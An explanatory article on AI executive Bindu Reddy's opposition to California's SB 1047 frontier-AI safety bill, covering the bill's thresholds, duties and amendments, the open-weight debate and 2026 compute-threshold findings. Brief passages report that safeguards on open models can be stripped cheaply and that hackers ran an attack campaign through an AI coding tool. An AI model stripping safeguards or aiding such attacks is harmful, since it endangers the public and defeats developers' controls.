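# Bindu Reddy's opposition to California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

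## What SB 1047 required, and who Bindu Reddy is

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco software company that sells AI tools to businesses and professionals. In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have set safety requirements for developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

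A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training compute, and it is a rough guide to the model's cost and power. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. These models are called open-weight, though most people in the 2024 debate said "open source". Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to suit a particular task. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of the original training.

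### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. It applied to any developer that did business in California, wherever the developer was based.

The bill defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that minimum, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. In 2024 nobody was known to have trained a model with that much computation. The bill's supporters used this as a selling point on their website, where *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* described covered models as larger than any then in existence.

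The bill covered a model only if it met both the compute and cost thresholds, so as computing got cheaper, models of a given size could drop out. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $50 million, a model of that size would no longer be covered, and only one about twice as large would be. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would change only with inflation.

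A company could also become a developer under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At prices where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, so at first the compute threshold would have been the harder one to meet. Fine-tuning below those thresholds did not make someone a developer or give them a developer's duties.

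Many of the original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies of the model and copies that someone had combined with other software. The clause on fine-tuned copies is oddly drafted and, read literally, covered only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. But a company that published its model's weights would still have had to consider what strangers might do with them, and most of the open-source objections started from that concern.

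The harms in question were extreme ones. "Critical harm" meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative caused it or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
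- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have violated the bill because its chatbot repeated a chemistry textbook. It also excluded harm done by a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

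### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to have protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by the developer", so it did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded.

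The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification by others, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Senior staff were responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

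Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It did not need state approval for a release, but the state could challenge its judgment afterwards.

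Much therefore depended on what counted as "reasonable care". The bill listed four considerations for a court, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The idea was not new. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, explains that Californians are already generally liable for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care.

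From January 2026, the bill also required a developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

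The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It also applied when an employee of a covered developer reported a dangerous model that was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's enforcement section. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to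 the model's users.

The bill also required cloud companies to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to establish whether the customer meant to train one.

The bill's last part concerned CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research that would be housed within the University of California if possible. The bill only set up a 14-member group to produce a plan for the cluster by January 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding the work in a later budget.

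### How the text changed in 2024

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and it went through ten amended versions in less than seven months. The early text was much stricter. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed for its 2 April hearing covered any model that used more than 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform about as well as one that did. It had no cost threshold, so as training methods improved, the second criterion might have covered quite cheap models.

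The March version also required more certainty from developers. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", and certify under penalty of perjury if it could. A developer that could not rule one out had to put safeguards in place before training. Developers would submit the certificates to a new Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology, which would also issue guidance and accredit outside certifiers. Developers who sold access to their models had to publish a uniform price schedule, a rule that was not in the final text.

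The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. In June, in the Assembly, Wiener added the $100 million cost test and dropped the clause about similar performance. The bigger changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 with amendments that answered several of the industry's complaints:

- Fine-tuning made a company a developer only if it cost more than $10 million.
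- The penalty of perjury went, although a senior officer still had to sign the compliance statement.
- The Frontier Model Division went as well. Developers would report to the attorney general, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would approve regulations written by an existing agency.
- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance".

The last of these is a fine but real legal distinction. To give assurance, a developer has to be able to say that the resulting model is safe enough. The care standard applies to the developer's conduct, so a developer who took sensible precautions could meet it even if something went wrong. Critics still thought the care standard was too heavy a burden.

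The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists every member by name. Senator Scott Wiener's press release from the same day, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the vote as 49–15. Both counts total 64, so they differ only in which side one vote was counted on.

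The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30–9, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Eight more senators voted against the bill than in May, although the text was now milder. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later.

### Reddy's career and her company

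Reddy's background is on the product side of the industry. According to the company biography on Abacus.AI's *About Us* page, she worked at Google from 2005 to 2009 as head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger. She then co-founded and ran Post Intelligence, which made AI tools for social media influencers and which Uber bought in 2017. After that she was a general manager at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, where her organisation launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, two services that let companies build their own deep-learning models.

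Reddy, who had spent years at Google and another of the largest technology companies, founded Abacus.AI in 2019 with Arvind Sundararajan, an engineer who had worked at Google and Uber. Its investors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Ram Shriram, who sits on Google's board.

By 2024 Abacus.AI was known among people who work with open-weight models. Its best-known release, Smaug-72B, came out early that year. According to *Smaug arrives!*, the company's page on the project, it was the first open-source model to average above 80 percent on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Abacus.AI made Smaug-72B by fine-tuning an existing model, which was itself another group's fine-tune of Qwen-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A smaller version was based on Yi-34B, also a Chinese model, and *Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct* was based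 on Meta's Llama 3.

The leaderboard result deserves some skepticism. Abacus.AI checked for contamination, meaning test questions that have leaked into a model's training data, and Smaug-72B got the highest possible contamination score on one of the six tests, a set of school mathematics problems. The model it was built on got the same score, and Meta's Llama 2 came close, so the problem was not limited to Abacus.AI. The company also helped develop LiveBench, a benchmark meant to address contamination. LiveBench, which the company describes in *Open-Source Generative AI*, regularly replaces its questions and marks answers against objectively correct solutions instead of using another model as the judge.

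Abacus.AI released Dracarys, a set of models fine-tuned for programming, the month the legislature voted. Reddy told VentureBeat, in *Open source Dracarys models ignite generative AI fired coding*, that the method improved the coding of "any open-source LLM" and that the company had shown this on models from Alibaba and Meta. Featherless' *Dracarys-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct* (2024), a listing on a model-hosting site, dates the Llama version to 14 August 2024, the day before the Appropriations Committee approved the softened bill.

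In a 2023 blog post, *Open Source LLMs, Fine-Tunes and RAG Based Vector Store APIs*, Abacus.AI called OpenAI's GPT-4 "prohibitively expensive, at scale" and offered to host versions of Llama 2 for customers at a price 60 to 120 times lower. It also sold fine-tuning as a service. Meta had paid to train Llama and published the weights, so Abacus.AI could build a product on top for a small part of that cost. The company therefore had a commercial interest in large developers continuing to publish their weights, and a law that discouraged this would have hurt it.

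That interest was indirect, though. A fine-tuned model could fall under SB 1047 only if its base model was a covered model, and none of the models Abacus.AI had built on by August 2024 was nearly large enough to qualify, so the bill would have placed no developer's duties on the company for Smaug or Dracarys. The risk to the company was that Meta might decide not to release some future Llama model. Its business also didn't depend entirely on open weights. Its ChatLLM subscription now sells access to more than 100 models, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

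## Reddy's posts before the veto, and the argument that the bill was premature

Reddy's only known comment on SB 1047 before the veto was a reply to Elon Musk on X, posted a day or two before the Assembly voted. Old posts on X are hard to search, and she may have written others.

### The reply to Musk

On 26 August 2024 Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill. He called this a "tough call" and expected it to upset some people. He said he had favoured AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk" (Carrier Management, 2024). The endorsement was unexpected, partly because Musk had his own AI company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, thought the law would probably affect Musk personally.

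Reddy answered within about a day that a bill was "premature" while people still "don't understand exactly how AI can be dangerous". The quotation comes from CryptoPolitan's *Elon Musk endorses California AI bill but tech bosses are divided* (2024), dated 27 August. The article also paraphrases her as asking why Musk would hurt xAI's prospects by endorsing the bill, but doesn't quote that remark. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance carried an unsigned copy of the same text, so the two pages are effectively one source.

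The direct quotation is probably accurate, but the exact meaning of the paraphrased question about xAI is less certain, because the article also misdescribes Musk's post. It says he called on developers to test their own models first, but he wrote nothing like that. The bill would have required testing, which may have caused the confusion.

If the paraphrase is right, Reddy assumed that the bill would burden xAI, which was reasonable given the cluster the company was building. Ari Paul, the founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, took the opposite view. Paul wrote that Musk had finished his data centre and now wanted "a regulatory moat", meaning rules that keep competitors out. A law can both cost a company money and protect it from competitors if it costs those competitors more. But that was Paul's argument, and Reddy did not mention startups, open source or the large labs in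 the reported remarks.

Her objection was also unlike most of the industry's complaints because it could not have been met by amending the bill. She thought it was too early for any such law, so she had no more reason to accept the bill after the Assembly softened it, eleven days before Musk's post.

### The case for waiting

A reply on X is not a worked-out argument, but this one has a clear enough structure:

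1. Nobody yet understands exactly how AI can be dangerous.
2. Legislators should understand a danger before they pass a law against it.
3. So California should not pass SB 1047 yet.

Reddy stated the first and the third. She left the second unsaid, and most of the disagreement is about that one.

The meaning of the first premise depends on the word "exactly". If it means that nobody could predict in detail what future models would do, the bill's supporters agreed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee and helped add the bill's whistleblower protections, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that AI might cause "harms that we cannot yet predict". She saw this as a reason to legislate, so that employees who saw something alarming could report it. People could therefore accept the first premise and still disagree about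 the bill.

The bill named specific dangers, from biological weapons to cyberattacks, which makes it harder to defend a stronger reading, that nobody had any real idea how AI could be dangerous. People disputed whether a model could add much to these dangers. Some of that dispute appears in the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto in September 2024, where signers could leave him a message. Einar Vollset, a co-founder of the investment fund TinySeed, wrote that the bill rested on "unfalsifiable beliefs". Zachary Kallenborn, an adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more measured, writing that AI risks were worth worrying about but that the state should assess and describe them better before regulating.

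As for the second premise, governments often regulate things they don't fully understand. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug because nobody knows beforehand what the drug will do to people. Many of SB 1047's duties, such as the tests, audits and incident reports, would likewise have helped people understand AI models. Waiting does that only if somebody does the research in the meantime. Without the bill, developers might still have tested their models, but they could have kept the results to themselves.

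A reader commenting on *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a round-up of positions by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, suggested that this was the main way the bill could reduce risk. The reader thought governments and the public would be more likely to notice signs of a dangerous capability, but conceded that companies might write reports that sounded good and told outsiders very little.

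Opponents have a decent answer to this. A legal duty to take care works best when people know roughly what care involves. Drug trials have agreed methods and measures of harm, but in 2024 tests for dangerous AI capabilities had neither. Eric Auld of Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, told Newsom that the bill was "quite premature" because "we don't yet know the appropriate safety standards for this technology". Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, said that "reasonable care" was not clear enough and that nobody can simulate in advance everything an AI system might do. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that companies would have to guess what a court would later find reasonable, so the safest course would be to copy everyone else, and better safety methods would look like a legal risk.

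One of the four considerations the bill gave courts was how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers. This gives Chilson some support, because with only a handful of such developers and no settled practice, the comparison would have been of little use at first. But ordinary negligence law, which already applied to developers, has this problem with every new technology. With or without the bill, a developer whose model contributed to a disaster could have faced a jury with no settled standard. The bill would have let the attorney general act earlier, when a violation created an imminent threat, so a vague standard would have started to matter sooner.

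This objection is strong against one part of the bill, the rule that a developer could not release a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, because in 2024 there was little basis for deciding what was unreasonable. It is much weaker against the duties to test, publish and report, and against the protection of whistleblowers, because a company can do all of these things before anyone has settled how safe a model must be. In her reply, Reddy opposed passing the bill without distinguishing between these parts.

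How much harm waiting could do depends on whether the dangers of AI develop gradually or suddenly. In *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a law like this makes the most difference if they develop gradually, so that governments can respond step by step. An opponent could reply that gradual dangers also leave time to legislate after the first signs appear. That reply holds only if the first signs are small and the legislature acts quickly. SB 1047 took almost seven months to pass, and its audits would not have begun until January 2026.

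A reader argued in another comment under Mowshowitz's article that anyone against the bill must believe at least one of four things: that no near-term catastrophic risk justifies this much regulation, that companies shouldn't be liable for such risks, that better alternatives exist, or that the bill wouldn't work. Reddy's reply doesn't fit the list neatly, because saying that nobody understands the danger is different from saying that it is small. The closest match is the third option, with a later and better-informed law as the alternative. That position is reasonable, but it needs some account of what people would have to learn before the time was right. Reddy gave none, at least in her surviving words, and without one a critic could call any AI law premature for as long as models keep changing.

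Later events bear slightly on the first premise. Senator Scott Wiener's office put cyberattacks on critical infrastructure first when it listed the harms the bill targeted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had run an attack campaign largely through Claude Code, its programming tool. So lawmakers had identified a real kind of danger, but it doesn't follow that they had good enough evidence for it in 2024, or that the bill would have stopped these attacks. The bill counted only catastrophic cyberattacks as critical harms, and a hacking campaign is not by itself evidence of harm on that scale.

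### The campaign against the bill

Opponents had been criticizing the bill for more than six months when Reddy replied to Musk. The week Wiener introduced it, the policy analyst Dean Ball warned in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (Hyperdimensional) that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". On 29 April 2024, Jeremy Howard of the research company Answer.AI published a submission against it, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, raised concerns in May. All three made open source central to their case.

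The effort grew after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI and has a large readership among programmers, used his newsletter to urge people to speak out. His letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* defended open research. In a later one, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he argued that the state should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Unlike Reddy's argument, this objection to SB 1047 would still apply after scientists had worked out every danger.

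By 7 June startup founders were stepping up their efforts to limit or kill the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Two investors organised much of the opposition. One was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which released a podcast episode, *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, in which Midha predicted that most startups would have to leave for friendlier places. The other was Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups. Wiener defended the bill before a sceptical crowd at its headquarters, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

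In late June a16z published an open letter against the bill. Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July, accusing them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", and told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". He had a point about accuracy, since Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including the meaning of perjury and the range of developers covered. Mowshowitz went further and blamed a "systematic well-funded disinformation campaign from a16z and others". The charge of misdescribing the bill does not apply to Reddy's reply, because she made no claim about what the bill contained.

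In August, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, published an opinion piece in Fortune against the bill. In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Garrison Lovely says that her piece wrongly claimed the shutdown requirement would in effect destroy the open-source community, and that Fortune did not mention a16z's investment in her startup. Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, cited Li in a letter asking Newsom for a veto. According to Sherwood News, they sent it shortly before the Appropriations Committee's vote on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also cited Li. Context noted that Pelosi was now on the same side as the a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, while Musk was on the side of labour groups and the feminist organisation NOW.

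After the bill passed, opponents appealed to Newsom. The best-known appeal was the *Open Letter*. People often call it the academics' letter because the first three signers listed, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, are Berkeley computer scientists. Most of the other signers were founders, engineers and investors. Three worked at a16z or its cryptocurrency arm. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

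The letter's wording suggests that the academics and the investors were not working separately. Its central sentence warns that the bill would "have a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but also on small businesses. The same words appear in the passage of a16z's June letter that Fortune quotes, so someone either shared the text or copied it.

Neither Reddy nor Abacus.AI was among the 228 entries on the *Open Letter* by mid-September. It is unclear whether she signed the startup founders' letter that Y Combinator organised in June. One critic of the bill collected posts against it by 35 people on X from 28 April to 5 May, and none of the posts was hers.

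On this evidence, Reddy took part in the public argument but had no visible role in organising the opposition. Several of the bill's opponents openly lobbied the officials who would decide on it. Reddy was publicly answering another technology executive, and there is no sign that she approached a legislator or the governor's office.

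## Whether the bill would have hurt small developers and protected large labs

Reddy's reply to Musk was about timing. Most of the bill's other opponents were more worried that SB 1047 would burden startups and open-source developers, and that this would give large labs an advantage. Reddy made neither argument in her known remarks before the veto, so this section examines other people's arguments.

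### Which developers had to comply

A common approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was the most powerful open-weight model up to then. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

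6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Understanding AI reports the same figure from Meta. It is less than 40% of the bill's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it.

Now take a small company that fine-tunes a 72-billion-parameter model, the size of Abacus.AI's Smaug-72B, on one billion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 operations

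That is about 70,000 times below the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in the bill's final text. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the computing would cost about $430, while the bill's cost threshold was $10 million. The company would have to fine-tune on about 69 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold, more than four times what Meta used to train Llama from scratch.

Opponents disputed that the bill spared small companies. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it. As evidence, it cited the many AI startups that had raised more than $100 million. But the threshold counted only the computing cost of training a single model, and startups also have to spend money on staff, failed experiments and running their products.

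The firm also predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups. It counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. But that threshold was for fine-tuning, and the three models, including Llama 3.1 405B, were trained from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26. The firm also cited Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to get more powerful at little extra cost. Cheaper computing makes it easier to reach 10^26 operations but harder to spend $100 million on them.

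Its last complaint was that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings lists this claim among the misreadings of the bill. A modified copy could count as a derivative however little the change cost, but the safety duties fell on developers, and making a derivative did not make someone a developer.

Andrew Ng had a better case in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, because he was describing an earlier draft. Under that draft, fine-tuning a model with enough computation brought a developer under the law whatever it cost, and a new state body could change the computation threshold. Ng feared that even small teams might have to hire an auditor. The August amendments addressed this by adding the $10 million cost test for fine-tuning.

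Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, still objected after the bill had passed. It complained that regulators would control the compute thresholds with no duty to update them as AI proved safe. This is only partly right, because the final text required the state agency to update them every year so that they applied to models posing a significant risk. But the agency could decide which models those were. It could not change the cost thresholds, which Zvi Mowshowitz emphasised in his *Guide to SB 1047* to reassure small developers. He wrote that only some whistleblower protections applied below $100 million in training costs, or $10 million for fine-tuning, and that changing this would take another law.

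The final bill did not directly regulate ordinary startups. A few very well-funded ones might eventually have trained covered models, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is not small in the sense most critics meant.

### Open-weight models and other people's changes

Even a startup that is exempt from a law can suffer if the law changes what its suppliers do. Ben Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, made the most careful version of this argument. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he had an interest in the outcome. He granted that nothing in the bill expressly prohibited open models. But he argued that a company cannot control what people do with weights it has published, and will stop publishing them if the law holds it responsible for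 those uses. Startups that had built on free models would then have to buy access from a few firms.

If Meta had published a Llama model large enough to be covered and a stranger had removed its safeguards, Meta would still have been the only developer with duties under the bill, because the stranger's changes would have fallen far below the fine-tuning thresholds. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Meta would have had to account for such changes in its tests, and the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk might have stopped it from publishing the model at all.

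The bill's clause on fine-tuned copies would have given Meta a weak defence at most. Read literally, the oddly drafted clause left out copies that cost little to make, but the bill also counted harm that the original model had materially enabled.

Wiener told a town hall in 2024 that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The final text set the threshold for this at 3 × 10^25 operations, or about $30 million of computing at the prices used above, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for models fine-tuned with less.

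Several of the critics' specific objections were weaker than this general one. The best known was to the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Andreessen Horowitz said in its August letter that this applied to every covered model, including copies outside the developer's control. Wiener had said at the town hall that it did not apply to such copies, but the June amendments stated that limit only in the clause on derivatives, so the firm's reading was fair at the time. The final amendments added the same limit to the clause on covered models, after which the objection no longer applied.

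Brooks also objected to a duty to ensure that a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably" attributed to it. He compared this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The quotation omits that the bill required only reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible". That might not be much for an open-weight model. But the duty extended to derivatives the developer did not control, and nobody could say in advance how much a court would expect.

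That uncertainty might have been enough to stop a release, because a company's lawyers will usually advise caution when a law has several possible meanings and some of them are very expensive. Ng imagined a developer taking precautions that seemed sensible, and a jury deciding years later, when views of AI had changed, that they were not. Understanding AI doubted whether a company could defend itself by showing that its model did more good than harm, for instance by helping people find and fix security flaws.

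Brookings accepted that the bill could make open releases harder if a jury found it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. But it argued that this mattered only where existing negligence law did not already require the same care. Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed how much existing law required, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a reasonable point about a business customer whose software fails, but it has little to do with the victims of a biological weapon, who have no contract with the developer and whose losses are not purely financial.

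The bill did add to existing law, though. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the attorney general could seek a court order to enforce any part of the bill before any harm had occurred. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, but the text supports Anthropic's reading. The bill ties fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, but sets no such condition for court orders. The state could therefore have asked a judge to block an open release based on a disputed risk assessment.

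There was also some evidence that Meta would hold back a model for legal reasons. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Meta had just decided not to offer a new Llama model in the European Union because of its rules. The bill would soon have become relevant to Meta. In its letter, the firm cited an estimate that AI training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months.

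Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". His conclusion holds if the model is likely to help someone cause a catastrophe, but a company might withhold a model only because it fears a lawsuit, and a vague standard makes it hard to tell the two cases apart.

The critics were right that the bill could have deprived startups of some future open-weight models, but wrong to call this the end of open source. Every model below the thresholds, including all the Llama models that existed in 2024, would have stayed available. Understanding AI expected weaker models to remain open while only closed companies sold stronger ones.

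### Would the large labs have gained?

Rules can protect established companies because some compliance costs are fixed. Suppose the audit, safety protocol and legal advice cost every developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of a $5 billion annual budget, but 2.5 percent of a $200 million one. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies" of lawyers on staff, while startups have to hire expensive outside counsel. Ng thought the costs would shut out open-source contributors with no revenue, and Mozilla feared that the bill would concentrate AI even further in a few large companies.

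Under the bill's cost test, a company that trained a $50 million model would have paid nothing, so the smallest developers would have had an advantage over the large labs. The disadvantage would have fallen on firms just able to afford a covered model, which would also have been starting from scratch on safety protocols. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already paid part of the cost of complying because, according to Anthropic's letter, they had safety frameworks similar to the protocols the bill required, while some other companies had none.

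The bill could also have protected large labs by discouraging the release of open-weight models. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, said at Y Combinator that such models let more small players bring their ideas to market. If Meta stopped publishing its best ones, some of their users would instead pay companies that sell access to closed models. Meta would gain much less than those companies, so the large labs did not all have the same interest in the bill.

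Their public positions do not look like those of companies that had designed the bill for their own benefit:

- OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It wanted the federal government to regulate the most advanced models, since weapons risks are a matter of national security, and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. He was nearly right: OpenAI objected to the state enforcing safety protocols, but hardly discussed what the protocols had to contain.
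- Google and Meta objected in letters of their own, according to ThePrint. Meta said that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development.
- Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. After the August changes it judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It expected the burden to be manageable for companies like itself and thought the bill largely exempted smaller ones.

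Wiener answered the charge that tech giants had drafted the bill by pointing to their opposition. At the town hall, he said they had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", Transformer reports. The bill's known sponsors were advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Wiener also said he had rejected proposals to make companies get a licence before training a large model. A licence would have been a much more obvious barrier to newcomers.

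This is good evidence about who wanted the bill, since a company that expects a law to protect its business doesn't usually ask the legislature to reject it. It is weaker evidence about what the law would have done. A company may oppose a rule because of what it costs, even if the rule costs its rivals more. It may also want a federal law that suits it better, or misjudge the bill's effects. If the bill had favoured closed models over open ones, one would expect Meta to oppose it, as it did.

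Anthropic's position can also be read in two ways. The company helped shape the final text, and Brookings says the attorney general's powers were narrowed at Anthropic's request. Anthropic already had a safety framework, so its support for a law requiring one could be seen as an attempt to entrench itself. But narrowing those powers eased the bill for every covered developer, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also gave a different motive in its letter, saying that some companies had no such framework and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

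### What 2026 added

The argument about open-weight models returned in July 2026, this time in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that closer scrutiny of these models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

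Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that open models are harder to keep safe because a developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards once it has released the weights. Brooks had used the same fact in 2024 to argue that the law should not require control that developers don't have.

OpenAI was less hostile to open models than the headline suggests. It has released one itself, and a spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for open models but had not explained how it would work. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about state law. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without that requirement.

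The dispute makes the worry about entrenchment more plausible than it was in 2024, because companies that sell closed models were now asking for more attention to open ones. But it does not show that those companies wanted the same from SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

The other new evidence concerns the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold.

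SB 1047 required a covered model to pass both tests, so these Claude models would have been exempt in 2026 regardless of cost. That is awkward for Andreessen Horowitz, which had called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, because two years later a leading lab's models were mostly below the main threshold. It is just as awkward for the bill's supporters, because a law meant for the most capable models would have missed several of them. Newsom objected to size thresholds in his veto for much the same reason. In July 2024, Understanding AI had suggested that more efficient training might leave the bill "toothless".

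Anthropic concluded that the threshold should be lower. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believed its training was more efficient.

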